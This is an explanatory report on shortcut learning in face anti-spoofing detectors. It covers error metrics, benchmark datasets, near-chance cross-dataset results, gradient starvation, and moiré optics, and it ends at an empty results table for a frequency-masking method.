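# Shortcut learning in face anti-spoofing: moiré, reflections, paper edges and the failure on unseen attacks

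## What face anti-spoofing is and what counts as a shortcut

Face anti-spoofing, also called presentation attack detection (PAD), is the task of deciding whether a face in front of a camera belongs to a living person or is a spoof such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric system by showing something fake to its sensor. A bona fide, or live, presentation is a person using the camera normally. These systems unlock phones, open doors and approve payments, and many of them rely only on the image from an ordinary colour camera.

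Attacks come in three main classes. In a print attack, the camera records a photograph on paper, which may be flat, bent or partly cut away. In a replay attack, it records a photo or video on the screen of a phone, tablet or computer. In a mask attack, someone wears a copy of a face made of a material such as paper, resin or silicone. *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than a hundred methods, adds make-up attacks and partial attacks, which cover only one region of the face. It treats manipulation of the digital image as a separate problem.

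A face recogniser cannot do this job on its own, because it measures how closely the face in the picture resembles a stored one, and a good photograph of the right person resembles it very closely. Marcel (2025), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, a lecture from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, reports that five recognition systems accepted between 87.8% and 99.9% of the attacks. He adds that recognisers have become more vulnerable as they have become more accurate. The usual remedy is a separate detector, which either screens the picture before the recogniser receives it or produces a score that the system combines with the recogniser's. In Marcel's figures for four recognisers, adding detectors cut the share of accepted spoofs from around 90% to between 2.6% and 5.7%. He still considers the problem unsolved, and says the difficulty is generalising to unseen attacks, meaning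 attack types absent from the training data.

### How researchers count errors

A detector gives each video a score and compares it with a threshold to classify the video as live or an attack. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live faces that it rejects. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so any summary figure depends on the threshold chosen. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal.

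For the other common summary metrics, researchers fix the threshold beforehand, usually at the EER point of a separate development set, and apply it to the test set. The half total error rate (HTER) is the mean of the two error rates with all attacks pooled. The average classification error rate (ACER) is also a mean of two rates, but it can be stricter. In *A Competition on Generalized Software-based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Mobile Scenarios*, Boulkenafet, Komulainen and colleagues (2017) followed the ISO standard for such tests by computing APCER separately for each kind of attack and keeping only the highest rate.

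ACER = (highest APCER + BPCER) / 2

For example, a detector might be tested on 200 live videos, 200 print attacks and 200 replay attacks. If it rejects 10 live videos and accepts 4 prints and 40 replays at the fixed threshold, its BPCER is 5%, and its APCER is 2% for prints and 20% for replays. ACER averages the higher APCER with the BPCER, giving (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5%. HTER pools the attacks, so it averages 11% (44 of 400) with 5%, giving 8%. If a somewhat stricter threshold brings both pooled rates to 7%, the EER is 7%. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same measure.

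Chance is 50% on all of these scales. A detector that accepts everything has an APCER of 100% and a BPCER of 0%, which average 50%. Plain accuracy is less informative, because most datasets hold far more attacks than live faces. Idiap Research Institute's *Replay-Attack* page lists 80 live videos and 400 attacks in the test set of that widely used dataset. A detector that labelled every video an attack would be right 83% of the time.

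HTER and EER can also diverge when the dataset changes. Suppose a new camera shifts all scores in the same direction. Live faces may still score higher than spoofs, so the EER on the new data stays low, but the old threshold no longer separates the two groups well, so the HTER rises. A high HTER alone does not show that the scores have stopped separating live faces from spoofs.

### The datasets

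Seven datasets recur in this literature. Four of them are used so often in cross-dataset tests that the group is known as MCIO, after MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD (also written CASIA-MFSD), Replay-Attack (the I is for Idiap) and OULU-NPU.

| Dataset | Year | People | Live / spoof recordings | Attacks | Recording devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA | 2010 | 15 | 5,105 / 7,509 images | print | not reported |
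| CASIA-FASD | 2012 | 50 | 150 / 450 videos | print (including bent and cut), tablet replay | three levels of image quality |
| Replay-Attack | 2012 | 50 | 200 / 1,000 videos | print, phone and tablet replay | laptop webcam |
| MSU-MFSD | 2014 | 35 | 70 / 210 videos | print, phone and tablet replay | laptop and Android phone |
| OULU-NPU | 2017 | 55 | 990 / 3,960 videos | print (two printers), replay (two displays) | front cameras of six phones |
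| ROSE-Youtu | 2018 | 20 | 500 / 2,850 videos | print, monitor and laptop replay, paper masks | front cameras of five phones |
| SiW | 2018 | 165 | 4,478 videos in all | print, phone, tablet and monitor replay | 1080p cameras, among them a Canon EOS T6 |

The counts for NUAA and ROSE-Youtu come from Yu and colleagues. Those for Replay-Attack follow Idiap Research Institute but leave out 100 enrolment videos used only to test face recognisers. Catalogue entries from the US standards agency, NIST's *CASIA Anti-Spoofing Database* and NIST's *MSU Mobile Face Spoofing Database (MFSD)*, give the totals for CASIA-FASD and MSU-MFSD. Idiap Research Institute's *MSU Mobile Face Presentation Attack Database* page names the cameras used for MSU-MFSD. The totals for OULU-NPU and SiW come from their makers' pages, University of Oulu's *OULU-NPU* and Michigan State University's *SiW Spoof in the Wild Database*.

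Other papers report different dataset sizes. Kot (2017) lists 55 people and 440 videos for MSU-MFSD, while Zhang (2019), in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Large Scale Multi Modal Face Anti Spoofing*, lists 35 people and 440 videos. At eight videos per person, 55 people would make 440 videos and 35 would make 280. The larger figure therefore probably describes the full collection, only part of which was released, and Zhang seems to combine the number of people in the released part with the number of videos in the full collection. Zhang also lists 5,940 videos for OULU-NPU, but the dataset's makers report 4,950, which matches one live video and four attacks for each combination of 55 people, six phones and three sessions.

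The datasets also differ in how they were made. A Replay-Attack frame measures 320 by 240 pixels, and a 1080p frame in SiW has 27 times as many. According to NIST, the prints in MSU-MFSD are much better than those in the Idiap and CASIA sets, so the label "print attack" covers spoofs of different quality. A fixed stand held the photo or screen in half of the Replay-Attack spoofs, and the attacker held it by hand in the other half. Researchers call a shared combination of cameras, lighting, places and spoof materials a domain.

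An intra-dataset test uses held-out recordings from the training dataset, so it stays largely within one domain. Results are much worse in cross-dataset tests, where the recordings come from a different dataset and domain. Yu and colleagues report that many methods have an ACER below 5% on the hardest test within OULU-NPU, but most deep networks trained only on Replay-Attack exceed 20% HTER on CASIA-FASD. Some early cross-dataset results were close to chance.

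### What a shortcut is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a three-layer network learns to sort small pictures, each showing a star or a moon. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures of the same kind.

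At least three rules would produce that result. The network could classify by shape, which is the rule most people would have in mind, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules give the right answer every time on pictures of the same kind, so testing on such pictures can't distinguish between them. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons to other corners, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned location. Randomising the sizes of the stars and moons would have exposed a pixel-counting rule in the same way.

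A shortcut passes the ordinary test on held-out images from the same source as the training images, whereas an overfitted rule works on the training images but fails that test. Geirhos and colleagues cite a medical case similar to anti-spoofing, in which a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans performed surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise individual hospitals, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was in each to make its predictions.

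Face anti-spoofing detectors can easily learn shortcuts. Most deep detectors learn from binary supervision, in which each image is labeled only "live" or "spoof", with no information about why it is a spoof. Yu and colleagues contrast this with telling men from women in photographs, where hair, clothing and face shape are plain to see. The material and geometric cues that distinguish a spoof are faint and have little to do with the content of the picture, and a network under binary supervision may learn an arbitrary cue instead, such as the frame of a screen. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common loss function for classification also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

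In such cases, they propose not crediting a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. They also require that a test for shortcuts use new images that differ clearly from the old ones, and that the intended solution still be well defined on those images. The second condition is easy to overlook in anti-spoofing. If a poor webcam has blurred away every visible difference between skin and paper, even a detector that uses the correct rule will fail, and that failure isn't evidence of a shortcut.

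### Three kinds of cue

The intended feature is less clear for faces than for stars and moons, where everyone agrees it is shape. Sorting the features a detector might use by their connection to the label helps, though the categories used here are this report's own, not standard ones.

An accidental cue correlates with the label only because of how the dataset was recorded. Examples include a pin that holds up the photo in every print attack and a room used only to film attacks. Filming the same attack in a different room removes the room cue.

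An attack trace is a physical effect of one kind of spoof. The best known is moiré, the wavy interference pattern that can appear when a camera photographs the fine grid of a screen. Moiré is good evidence of a screen because the screen causes it, so it is not a spurious cue for replay attacks. But its absence does not show that a face is live, since a paper print or a mask produces none. A binary detector that has learned to look only for moiré will classify any face without it as live.

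A liveness cue is a property of the living face itself, such as its relief or the faint change in skin colour with each heartbeat. These cues can also mislead a detector, even though they concern whether the face is live and so seem to correspond to shape in the toy example. A mask has relief, and Yu and colleagues point out that a replayed video easily mimics physiological signs of life.

### Three rival explanations for a failed test

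When a detector does well on its own dataset and badly on another, there are three possible explanations. We can't tell from the result alone which ones apply, and more than one can be true of the same detector.

If the detector has learned a shortcut in the narrow sense, a rule that relies on accidental cues, then changing only the cue should change the classification. A live face with the cue added should be classified as a spoof, or an attack with the cue removed should be classified as live. Researchers often look for such cues with Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions that most raised a network's score for a class, but a heatmap alone cannot show whether the detector has learned a shortcut.

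The detector may instead have learned a real but incomplete cue, usually an attack trace. Its errors should then depend on the type of attack. A detector that relies on moiré should still catch replays in a new dataset, as long as the cameras there can record the pattern, but it should miss prints and masks. This can also count as a shortcut under the broad definition of Geirhos and colleagues, since the rule fails when conditions change. The remedy is to give the detector further cues, rather than to clean up the recordings as one would to remove an accidental cue.

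Changed recording conditions may also explain the failure. A new camera, new lighting or stronger compression can weaken a valid cue or shift all the scores past the old threshold. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results of models trained on Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA-FASD to serious differences in lighting and camera resolution. In the same survey, they warn that binary supervision leads networks to rely on screen frames. Both explanations can be true, but the error rate doesn't show how much each contributes.

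A cross-dataset test changes the people, rooms, cameras and spoof materials all at once, so it is hard to tell which change made a detector fail. Boulkenafet and colleagues designed OULU-NPU to test some of these changes separately. Protocol I tests detectors in a session with new lighting and a new background, Protocol II on a printer and display absent from the training set, and Protocol III on a phone camera absent from the training set. Protocol IV combines all three changes. Its test set for each phone has only 20 live videos and 40 attacks, so wrongly rejecting one live video raises that phone's BPCER by five percentage points. Small differences between methods on this protocol therefore deserve little weight.

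## Two early datasets: near-chance results after a change of dataset

CASIA-FASD and Replay-Attack both appeared in 2012. At first, researchers usually trained and tested a new detector on the same dataset, and the error rates looked promising. In 2013 and 2014, two groups trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on the other, and most of the error rates were close to chance.

### How the recordings differ

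*On the Effectiveness of Local Binary Patterns in Face Anti-spoofing* (Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, 2012) describes how Replay-Attack was made. Each person sat in front of a 13-inch MacBook. The team filmed everyone against a plain background under a fluorescent lamp, and again against a varied background in daylight. They then filmed prints, phone screens and tablet screens in the same two settings. Both settings occur in live videos and in attacks, so lighting and background alone don't reveal the label.

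Other parts of the set-up do correlate with the label. Live clips last 15 seconds and attack clips about 10, although a single-frame detector can't use this. Spoofs on a fixed stand also move less than a live person. The framing probably matters more. Yang, Lei and Li (2014), in *Learn Convolutional Neural Network for Face Anti-Spoofing*, point out that in Replay-Attack the fake picture also fills the background, so the camera records copies of both the wall and the face. In CASIA-FASD, the real room stays visible around the spoof, and a wide crop often includes the edge of the photo.

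CASIA-FASD varies the camera more. *A 3D Mask Face Anti-spoofing Database with Real World Variations* reports that the dataset uses three cameras for low, middle and high image quality. Each person appears in one live video and three attacks at each quality, so the camera doesn't predict the label within this dataset. NIST notes that all the spoofs were made from the high-quality live recordings. Moving from one dataset to the other changes the framing, the cameras and some of the attacks.

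### The cross-tests of 2013 and 2014

Chingovska and colleagues had already seen one of their texture detectors generalize poorly within the older NUAA dataset. Its error was 0.11% on images set aside from the training set to choose the threshold, and 19.03% on the test set.

*Can face anti-spoofing countermeasures work in a real world scenario?* (de Freitas Pereira, Anjos and colleagues, 2013) ran the cross-test on three published detectors. The first compares the amount of movement in the face with the amount in the background. The second uses local binary patterns (LBP), a hand-designed description of texture. It records which of each pixel's neighbours are brighter, counts how often each pattern occurs in the face, and passes the counts to a classifier. The third, LBP-TOP, applies the same idea across successive frames, so it also describes movement.

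A year later, Yang and colleagues tried a convolutional neural network (CNN), which learns its own features from images. They believed they were the first to use one for face anti-spoofing. The network had five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and a separate classifier used its features to make the final decision.

The table gives HTERs in per cent. The figures in brackets are as printed in *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Jourabloo and Liu, 2018), which collected earlier cross-test results. The CNN row is for single frames cropped to the face.

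| Detector | Trained and tested on CASIA-FASD | Trained and tested on Replay-Attack | Trained on CASIA-FASD, tested on Replay-Attack | Trained on Replay-Attack, tested on CASIA-FASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 30.33 | 11.79 | 50.25 (50.2) | 48.28 (47.9) |
| LBP | 23.19 | 15.45 | 47.05 (55.9) | 57.90 (57.6) |
| LBP-TOP | 23.75 | 8.51 | 50.64 (49.7) | 61.33 (60.6) |
| CNN | 7.38 | 2.14 | 48.80 (48.5) | 45.49 (45.5) |

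Most of the bracketed figures are within a percentage point of the originals. The exception is LBP trained on CASIA-FASD, for which Liu and colleagues report 55.9% and the original paper has 47.05%. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but both figures are near chance.

The CNN made far fewer errors than the hand-crafted methods when trained and tested on the same dataset, but had almost no advantage when tested on a different one. Its low intra-dataset error therefore did not indicate how well it would transfer.

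De Freitas Pereira and colleagues suspected that overfitting was part of the problem. The classifiers in the two texture methods kept about 35% of the training examples as reference points for their decision boundary, which suggests that they fitted the training data too closely. But the motion detector used a network with only five hidden neurons and also fell to chance, so overfitting alone is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

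The framing may explain the motion result better. When someone holds up a photo that fills the picture, the face and its background move together, whereas a live person moves in front of a still wall. The detector relies on this difference in Replay-Attack. In CASIA-FASD, the photo moves in front of a still room, much as a live head would. Even when trained on CASIA-FASD itself, the detector had an HTER of 30.33%, which fits this account. If so, the detector learned a real attack trace that appears only when the spoof fills the picture. But HTER doesn't show which kind of error increased, so it can't confirm this.

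Yang and colleagues also varied how much background the network saw, using five crops that ranged from the face alone to a much wider view. They repeated each test with one, two and three frames. When the network was trained on CASIA-FASD and tested on Replay-Attack, the average HTER fell from 51.91% with the tightest crop to 33.34% with the widest. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 46.24% with the tightest crop to 39.49% with the middle one, then rose slightly. The best single result, 23.78%, is probably partly luck, because the same network had an error of 38.80% on Replay-Attack's development set and the versions with two and three frames had test errors of about 38%.

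The tight face crops gave the worst cross-dataset results, even though they mostly exclude screen frames and paper edges. The network therefore probably learned something within the face region, such as texture, blur or colour. This complicates the idea that networks under binary supervision fail because they rely on screen frames, a possibility that Liu and colleagues also raise.

### Why training favours the easy cue

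The usual way of training a classifier makes such failures likely. Most networks learn by reducing the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. Let y be 1 for a spoof and 0 for a live face, and let p be the probability of a spoof that the network assigns to an image. The loss for that image is

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

In the simplest network, each feature x has a weight w, and p is a logistic function of the weighted sum. The gradient for each weight, which determines how far training moves it, is then

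∂L/∂w = (p − y)x

The factor p − y is the residual, the amount by which the network is still wrong about the image. An untrained network gives a spoof a score of about 0.5, so the residual is about 0.5 in size. Once the score reaches 0.98, the residual is only 0.02, and the image moves the weights 25 times less. All the features in the image share this residual, so if one feature has already brought the score to 0.98, little error is left to train the network on the others.

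Suppose a training set has 100 spoofs and 100 live images. A visible edge appears in 98 of the spoofs and two of the live images. A faint texture appears in every spoof and no live image, so it is the better cue, but the edge is a much stronger signal in the pixels, so the network learns it sooner. At the start, each spoof pushes the texture's weight up by 0.5 units, for a total of 50.

Now suppose the network has fully learned the edge and nothing else. It scores images with an edge 0.98 and images without one 0.02. The push on the texture's weight is then 98 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.98 = 3.92 units, less than 8% of what it was. Half of that comes from the two spoofs without an edge. If every spoof had an edge and no live image did, the remaining push would also fade as the scores approached 0 and 1.

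Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. In their account, the most frequent features in a dataset prevent the network from learning others that are less frequent but equally informative. They also proved, under assumptions they acknowledge are strong (a small network and cleanly separable data), that the network learns frequent classes and large inputs sooner.

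*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives the idea a formal definition. One feature starves another if making it stronger reduces the trained network's response to the other. In symbols, with s₁ for the strength of feature 1 and z₂* for the final response to feature 2, starvation means

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy when two features are coupled in training and feature 1 is stronger. The proof covers very wide networks, whose behaviour is close to linear, but a small experiment shows the same effect in a network with 500 hidden units. When a slight shift in the data made two groups of points separable along the horizontal axis alone, the network stopped using the vertical axis. Longer training and several standard remedies for overfitting made no difference. A penalty on large outputs did help, perhaps because a less certain network still has a residual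 to learn from on each example.

*Gradient Starvation* notes that starvation can protect against overfitting if the dominant feature is equally reliable in training and testing. This condition holds in most tests within a single dataset but may fail when the dataset changes.

Related work calls the general tendency simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used datasets in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. It scrambled one kind of feature at a time and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a spoof detector, AUC would be the probability that a randomly chosen spoof scores higher than a randomly chosen live face, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the complex ones left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them. Networks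 trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they were able to learn the complex features but didn't when the simple one was available.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that such experiments use partly artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in natural images. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. These experiments show how training could produce a shortcut in an anti-spoofing detector, but because none of them used faces, they can't show that it did so in the cross-tests.

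The amount of data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a complex rule takes more bits to describe but may leave fewer bits of uncertainty about the labels. In the invented training set, the edge rule leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty per image. If an exact texture rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe, it needs fewer bits in total only beyond about 35,000 images. If the edge were a perfect cue, the texture rule would always need more bits in total, however many similar images the researchers added.

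CASIA-FASD has 240 training videos and Replay-Attack has 360. Frames within one video are nearly alike, so thousands of frames add much less information than thousands of separate recordings would. A model trained on so few videos will probably favor simple rules.

### From 2% error to worse than chance

In the invented example, a model that has learned the shortcut "edge means spoof" would accept the 2% of spoofs without an edge and reject the 2% of live images with one. Its ACER on data of the same kind would therefore be (2 + 2) / 2 = 2%, which would look excellent in an intra-dataset test.

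Suppose the makers of a new dataset frame their spoofs more tightly, so that only 10% of the spoofs and 2% of the live images show an edge. The same rule now accepts 90% of the attacks and still rejects few live faces (2%), so its ACER is (90 + 2) / 2 = 46%.

The result is worse if the new live images contain edges, such as those of door frames or pictures on a wall. If 60% of them do, the ACER is (90 + 60) / 2 = 75%. An ACER this far above 50% means that the cue is now more common in live images than in attacks, and reversing every decision would lower the ACER to 25%.

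### What a near-chance score leaves undecided

A detector with a good cue can produce almost the same figure if its scores shift past the old threshold. In another invented example, live faces score between 10 and 30, spoofs score between 60 and 80, and the threshold is 45. A new camera lowers every score by 40 points. Spoofs now score between 20 and 40, so the detector accepts every spoof and every live face, and its HTER is 50%.

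The edge rule at 46% and this detector at 50% are both near chance, but they can be distinguished by AUC, which depends on the order of the scores and not on a threshold. The detector's shifted scores still rank every spoof above every live face, so its AUC is 1.0 and a new threshold would fix it. The edge rule has an AUC of 0.54, and no threshold would help much. An EER measured on the new dataset serves a similar purpose.

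This distinction matters for the two historical tests because the researchers set their thresholds differently. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues kept the threshold from the training dataset, so a shift in the scores could have contributed to their results, but it can't explain all of them. The HTER can exceed 50% only at a threshold where the detector rejects live faces more often than spoofs. LBP-TOP reached 61.33% on CASIA-FASD, so its rejection rate was about 23 percentage points higher for live faces than for spoofs. With 360 test videos, chance would usually shift the HTER by only about three points, so the cue had probably reversed, as in the 75% case above.

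Yang and colleagues chose the CNN's threshold using data from the dataset they were about to test. The EER for face crops was still 48.22% on Replay-Attack's development set and 45.76% on the CASIA-FASD images used for the same purpose, so a badly placed threshold is not the main reason for the CNN's near-chance results. The table by Liu and colleagues lists the CNN beside three detectors from 2013, but the results are not directly comparable because only the CNN's threshold was chosen on the dataset being tested.

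Even a low AUC doesn't show whether a network learned a wrong cue or a valid one that the new camera recorded poorly. Some differences between live faces and spoofs evidently survived the change of camera, even though the 2014 CNN of Yang and colleagues had learned little from one dataset's face crops that worked on the other's. When trained on both datasets together, it had an HTER of 13.29% on CASIA-FASD and 3.25% on Replay-Attack with single face crops, although it may have learned a separate rule for each. Liu and colleagues list a hand-made colour-texture method that, when trained only on the other dataset, had an HTER of 30.3% on Replay-Attack and 37.7% on CASIA-FASD. Their own network, which learned from depth maps and pulse signals, reached 27.6% and 28.4%.

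## Moiré patterns from screens

The 2014 CNN probably relied on something within the face region, and moiré can appear there. When a camera photographs a display, moiré stripes or ripples may cover the whole picture. Moiré is unusual among anti-spoofing cues because simple optics predicts when a camera will record it and how it will vary between cameras.

### How two grids make stripes

A display and a camera sensor are both regular grids of pixels. The lens projects a small image of the display's grid onto the sensor, and each sensor pixel takes one brightness reading. If the readings are too far apart to capture the projected grid, they produce a coarser pattern that was never on the screen. This effect, called aliasing, also makes the spokes of a wheel seem to turn slowly backwards on film.

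Let p be the screen's pitch, the distance from one of its pixels to the next, and let s be the pitch of the sensor. The camera has focal length f and is at a distance d from the screen. If d is much larger than f, the lens shrinks the grid by a factor of about f/d. One screen pixel then covers p·f/d on the sensor, and the number of grid cycles per sensor pixel is

ν = s·d / (p·f)

A sensor that reads brightness once per pixel cannot register whole cycles that fit between two readings, so a grid with 1.15 cycles per pixel gives the same readings as one with 0.15. The frequency of the stripes in the picture is the distance from the grid's frequency ν, in cycles per pixel, to the nearest whole number. The spacing of the stripes in pixels is 1 divided by that distance.

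If a camera with a 4 mm focal length photographs a screen with a 0.078 mm pixel pitch from 300 mm away, each screen pixel covers 0.078 × 4 / 300 = 0.00104 mm on the sensor, or 1.04 micrometres. This example uses a single row of pixels and ignores lens blur and the sensor's colour filter. Two cameras that differ only in sensor pitch record different stripes.

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
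| Sensor pitch | 1.2 micrometres | 1.4 micrometres |
| Grid cycles per sensor pixel (ν) | 1.154 | 1.346 |
| Visible cycles per pixel | 0.154 | 0.346 |
| Distance between stripes | 6.5 pixels | 2.9 pixels |
| Contrast left after averaging within each pixel | 13% | 21% |

If two research groups each filmed the same screen with one of these cameras, their datasets would contain different traces of the same attack. A detector tuned to stripes 6.5 pixels apart could miss stripes 2.9 pixels apart. The spacing also varies within a dataset. At 310 mm instead of 300 mm, camera A's stripes are 5.2 pixels apart.

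The last row of the table shows why moiré is often faint. A real pixel collects light across its width, which in both cameras spans more than one grid cycle, so the bright and dark parts largely cancel. If the pixel is equally sensitive across its whole width, the remaining share of the contrast is |sin(πν) / (πν)|. Lens blur reduces the contrast further. In most sensors, a colour filter limits each pixel to one colour, so red, green and blue have separate, coarser sampling grids, and moiré often appears as faint coloured bands.

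### What resizing and compression do to the stripes

Software usually changes a picture before the detector receives it. Suppose it halves the width of the pictures from both cameras. Camera A's stripes end up 3.25 pixels apart and can still be seen. Camera B's would be about 1.4 pixels apart, which is too close for a digital picture to show, because each cycle of a pattern needs at least two pixels. Software that smooths the picture before shrinking it will remove Camera B's stripes, but software that only drops every second pixel will alias them again, so that they also end up 3.25 pixels apart. Resizing can therefore erase the trace from one dataset or make two different traces look the same.

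Compression tends to weaken moiré stripes. JPEG and most video formats save space by storing fine, faint detail coarsely or leaving it out, and moiré is often both fine and faint. A detector might therefore work on the original recordings from a phone but fail on compressed copies of them.

### A detector built from the optics

Garcia and de Queiroz, in *Face-Spoofing 2D-Detection Based on Moiré-Pattern Analysis*, used this theory to design a detector that needs no training. It filters the face image into several frequency bands and takes a Fourier transform of each, which shows how strongly waves of each frequency and direction contribute to the image. Moiré produces a few sharp peaks in the transform. The detector automatically chooses a cut-off for each transform and classifies the image as a spoof if less than 0.1% of the points exceed that cut-off.

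They describe the geometry with a pixel ratio, the number of camera pixels a feature covers divided by the number of screen pixels it covers. This ratio is the inverse of ν, so it is 0.87 for camera A and 0.74 for camera B. According to their analysis, moiré emerges only if the ratio is above 1. Under ideal sampling, aliased stripes can also appear below 1, but averaging within each pixel leaves them weak.

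For their main test, Garcia and de Queiroz photographed 50 faces on laptop, tablet and phone screens in 12 combinations of devices and distance, and saved the images without compression. The detector caught all 150 spoofs in the three combinations with a ratio above 2, but was less reliable at lower ratios. Above 2, the camera takes more than two readings per grid cycle and can record the grid at its true frequency. The detector may therefore have caught those 150 spoofs by finding the screen's grid directly, without any aliasing.

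The detector raised no false alarms on 50 live images, but with so few images the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The live images also came from existing face databases, so the phones and tablets in the experiment had photographed only spoofs. A fairer test would have used the same cameras to photograph live faces.

On Replay-Attack, however, the detector caught none of the 200 frames it examined, 50 from each of four attack videos. Garcia and de Queiroz attribute this to compression and low camera resolution, and the optics support their explanation. If a screen 1,024 pixels wide fills a frame 320 pixels wide, the pixel ratio is only about 0.3, and averaging leaves about 6% of the grid's contrast. Four videos are a small sample, and a trained network might detect a weaker trace than this program could. Even so, moiré probably does not explain the low error rates that early detectors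 reached within Replay-Attack.

### Moiré features on replays and prints

Patel, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Live face video vs. spoof face video*, instead trained a classifier on texture. They examined moiré separately in the red, green, blue and grey versions of each video, and compared the whole frame, the face, and the area between the nose and chin. To describe the patterns, they used LBP at several scales and DSIFT, which records the direction and strength of brightness changes at closely spaced points. They concluded that the method was very effective within and across datasets, including Replay-Attack and CASIA-FASD.

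This seems to conflict with the 0 of 200 result on Replay-Attack. The texture features may have detected moiré too weak to produce clear peaks. But LBP responds to any fine texture, and the 2012 LBP detector, which was not based on any theory of moiré, already separated many live faces from spoofs in that dataset. Good results with these features therefore do not show that the classifier relied on moiré stripes.

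A year later, *Secure Face Unlock* (Patel, Han and Jain, 2016) extended the work to prints and replays on smartphones. It covered surface reflections, colour distortion and shape changes as well as moiré, and introduced MSU-USSA, a dataset of more than 1,000 people. Its detector combined LBP with colour statistics, so it was no longer specific to screens.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Face presentation attack detection in mobile scenarios*, independently tested both methods among 30 detectors on OULU-NPU, MSU-USSA and Replay-Mobile, a dataset of 40 people filmed with a tablet and a phone. From the original work, they list an average HTER of 4.87% for the 2015 method and an EER of 3.84% for the 2016 method. Both methods did much worse in their own tests, especially across datasets. The table gives ACERs in per cent and includes the network ResNet-50 for comparison because it had the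 lowest average cross-dataset error of the 30.

| Trained on | Tested on | 2015 moiré features | 2016 texture and colour | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULU-NPU | OULU-NPU | 26.98 | 15.83 | 7.19 |
| Replay-Mobile | Replay-Mobile | 7.28 | 4.88 | 0.91 |
| MSU-USSA | MSU-USSA | 17.76 | 12.95 | 10.00 |
| OULU-NPU | Replay-Mobile | 41.74 | 20.87 | 28.87 |
| OULU-NPU | MSU-USSA | 46.69 | 41.32 | 22.09 |
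| Replay-Mobile | OULU-NPU | 38.58 | 43.85 | 47.47 |
| Replay-Mobile | MSU-USSA | 21.15 | 56.22 | 41.53 |
| MSU-USSA | OULU-NPU | 47.74 | 53.02 | 24.41 |
| MSU-USSA | Replay-Mobile | 47.33 | 43.95 | 10.66 |

The average ACER over the six cross-dataset tests was 40.54% for the 2015 method and 43.21% for the 2016 method. Part of the intra-dataset error came from the classifier. With a different classifier, the ACER within MSU-USSA fell from 17.76% to 7.72% for the 2015 features and from 12.95% to 3.29% for the 2016 features.

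Results for separate attack types can show whether a detector relied on moiré, which the cross-dataset averages can't. Such a detector should catch far more replays than prints, but the results on OULU-NPU and Replay-Mobile don't seem to fit that pattern. On the hardest protocol of OULU-NPU, the 2015 features had an ACER of 46.25% on replays and 49.17% on prints, both close to chance. On Replay-Mobile, the error was 26.04% for videos on a screen and 38.54% for photos on the same screen, with prints in between at 31.25% and 34.37%.

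Resizing may explain why, because Jia and colleagues shrank the faces from both video datasets to 64 by 64 pixels. If a face was originally 640 pixels wide, stripes 6.5 pixels apart would end up 0.65 pixels apart, too fine for the smaller image to show. The comparison is therefore good evidence against these features at that image size, but little evidence about moiré in full-resolution images.

### Frequency shortcuts in deep networks

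An image can be broken down into waves, from broad ones that carry shading to fine ones that carry texture, and a frequency band is a range of these waves. A deep network is not usually given the bands where moiré appears, so it may rely on whichever bands most easily separate the training images. Cao and Ma (2025) argue in *Towards Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing from a Frequency Shortcut View* that earlier anti-spoofing networks do this, and that a few easy bands can become a shortcut.

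Similar claims appear in neighbouring fields. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He et al.) argues that such shortcuts lie in a dataset's dominant frequencies, and proposes disturbing those frequencies during training. *FreqDebias* (2025) applies a related idea to deepfake detection.

Cao and Ma's method has three main parts. The first is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into internal features and then tries to build an output from them. Here the input is a colour image and the output must match the frequency content of its greyscale version. The network therefore has to keep fine detail that a classifier might discard, and there is less need for it to keep the colours and general look of a particular dataset.

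The second part, dynamic frequency masking, selects and suppresses bands in the autoencoder's features that are probably serving as shortcuts during training, so the network has to use others. This counters gradient starvation, because hiding an easy band restores some of the error that drives further learning. The third part weakens frequency-domain information that reflects a dataset's style. An additional loss term, the triplet loss, pulls the features of images in the same class together and pushes the two classes apart.

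Cao and Ma evaluated the method on MCIO by training on three datasets and testing on the fourth. The table gives HTERs in per cent for the full method and for versions with one part changed.

| Version | Tested on MSU-MFSD | Tested on CASIA-FASD | Tested on Replay-Attack | Tested on OULU-NPU | Mean HTER | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
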